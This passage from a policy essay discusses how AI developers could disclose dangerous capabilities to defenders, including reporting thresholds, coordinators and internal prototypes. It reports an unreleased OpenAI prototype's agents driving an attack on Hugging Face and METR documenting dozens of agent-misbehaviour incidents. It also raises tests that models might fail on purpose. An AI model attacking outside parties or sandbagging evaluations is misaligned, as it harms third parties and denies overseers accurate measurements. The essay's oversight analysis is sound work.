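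Giving defenders private notice before publication works only if malicious people either don't yet know that the capability is available or can't get access to a model that has it. With a closed model, they may still lack access after publication, which weakens the case for keeping the capability's existence secret. With an open-weight model, anyone who learns of the capability can use it. The finder then has a stronger reason to notify defenders privately, but defenders have less time, because others may discover the capability at any moment.

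Many of the experts complained that nobody has defined dangerous capabilities precisely. A vague duty to report could lead cautious companies to report everything and swamp the coordinator, while others report nothing because they aren't sure the law would protect them. A threshold based on the computing used in training is clearer, but it will miss more and more models as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing. Thresholds based on test results would fit better, provided the tests aren't easy to fail on purpose.

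The proposal also needs updating. It took its working definition from a 2023 executive order, revoked by President Trump in January 2025, that also required some developers to report to the government. It asks Congress to appoint a coordinator, but the June 2026 framework may or may not fill a similar role.

A government coordinator has a conflict of interest too, because the same government has agencies that defend networks and agencies that break into them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the United States should give other countries credible signals that it won't turn a reported capability into a weapon. Such a commitment would be difficult to verify. A fixed date for publishing at least the existence of each capability would limit how long an agency could keep a report secret, but it would conflict with the proposal's aim of giving defenders "maximal time to respond".

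If the coordinator mostly stored measurements, it would be a less attractive target for thieves than the jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. It could ask for prompts and outputs only when a defender needed them.

### Models that are never released

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did the most to drive the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. No customer needed a warning about it. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

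Outsiders still had good reasons to want the facts. Hugging Face suffered even though it wasn't a customer for the prototype. Other companies run similar tests on their own unreleased models, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

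Findings about unreleased models are also the hardest to check. With a public model, a sceptic can open an account and repeat the test. METR couldn't query the prototype, so it relied on about 1,300 records of agents' activity and a large archive of their messages. OpenAI supplied both, and some relevant activity was missing from both. Forlini notes that OpenAI's technical report also left out the prompt the company gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how much the instructions contributed to the agents' behaviour. If publishing the prompt seemed risky, OpenAI could have given it to METR for comment.

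Most rules on reporting capabilities apply around the time of release. The US framework provides for access before a release, so a prototype that stays inside the company may never be examined. The EU's code calls for a risk report before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether the code covers purely internal models. The clearest exception is California, where companies send summaries of risk from internal use to a state emergency office, but that office can't easily check their accuracy.

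A company can legitimately keep its training method for a prototype secret, since rivals would copy it. It could still disclose that a model of roughly this ability exists, how it scored on a test that outsiders know, and whether the model has acted against anyone outside the company. Disclosure would show rivals that they were behind and might make them hurry, which is the best argument for telling defenders first and the public a little later.

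Early warning is most useful to defenders when the developer doesn't plan to release the model. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months starts when a closed model is released, not when its developer first saw what it could do. If a developer tests a capability three months before it would release a comparable product and warns network operators that day, the operators get 7 to 10 months to prepare. If it says nothing because it doesn't plan to release that model, the operators may first hear of the capability when a competitor's model has it.
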